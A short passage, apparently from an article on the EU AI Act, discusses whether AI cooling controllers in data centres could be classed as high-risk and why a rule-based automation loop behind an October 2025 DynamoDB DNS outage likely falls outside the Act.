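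It is less clear how the rules classify cooling controllers. A controller that saves electricity in a data centre is mainly an optimiser. But if the data centre runs an emergency call service, a cooling failure could endanger people, and the exclusion for optimisers might no longer apply. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that, under draft Commission guidance, AI in regulated products can be high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. Calling a controller an efficiency tool may therefore not keep it out of the high-risk category.

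The loop that emptied DynamoDB's DNS record in October 2025 probably falls outside the AI Act for another reason. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, however much depends on it.
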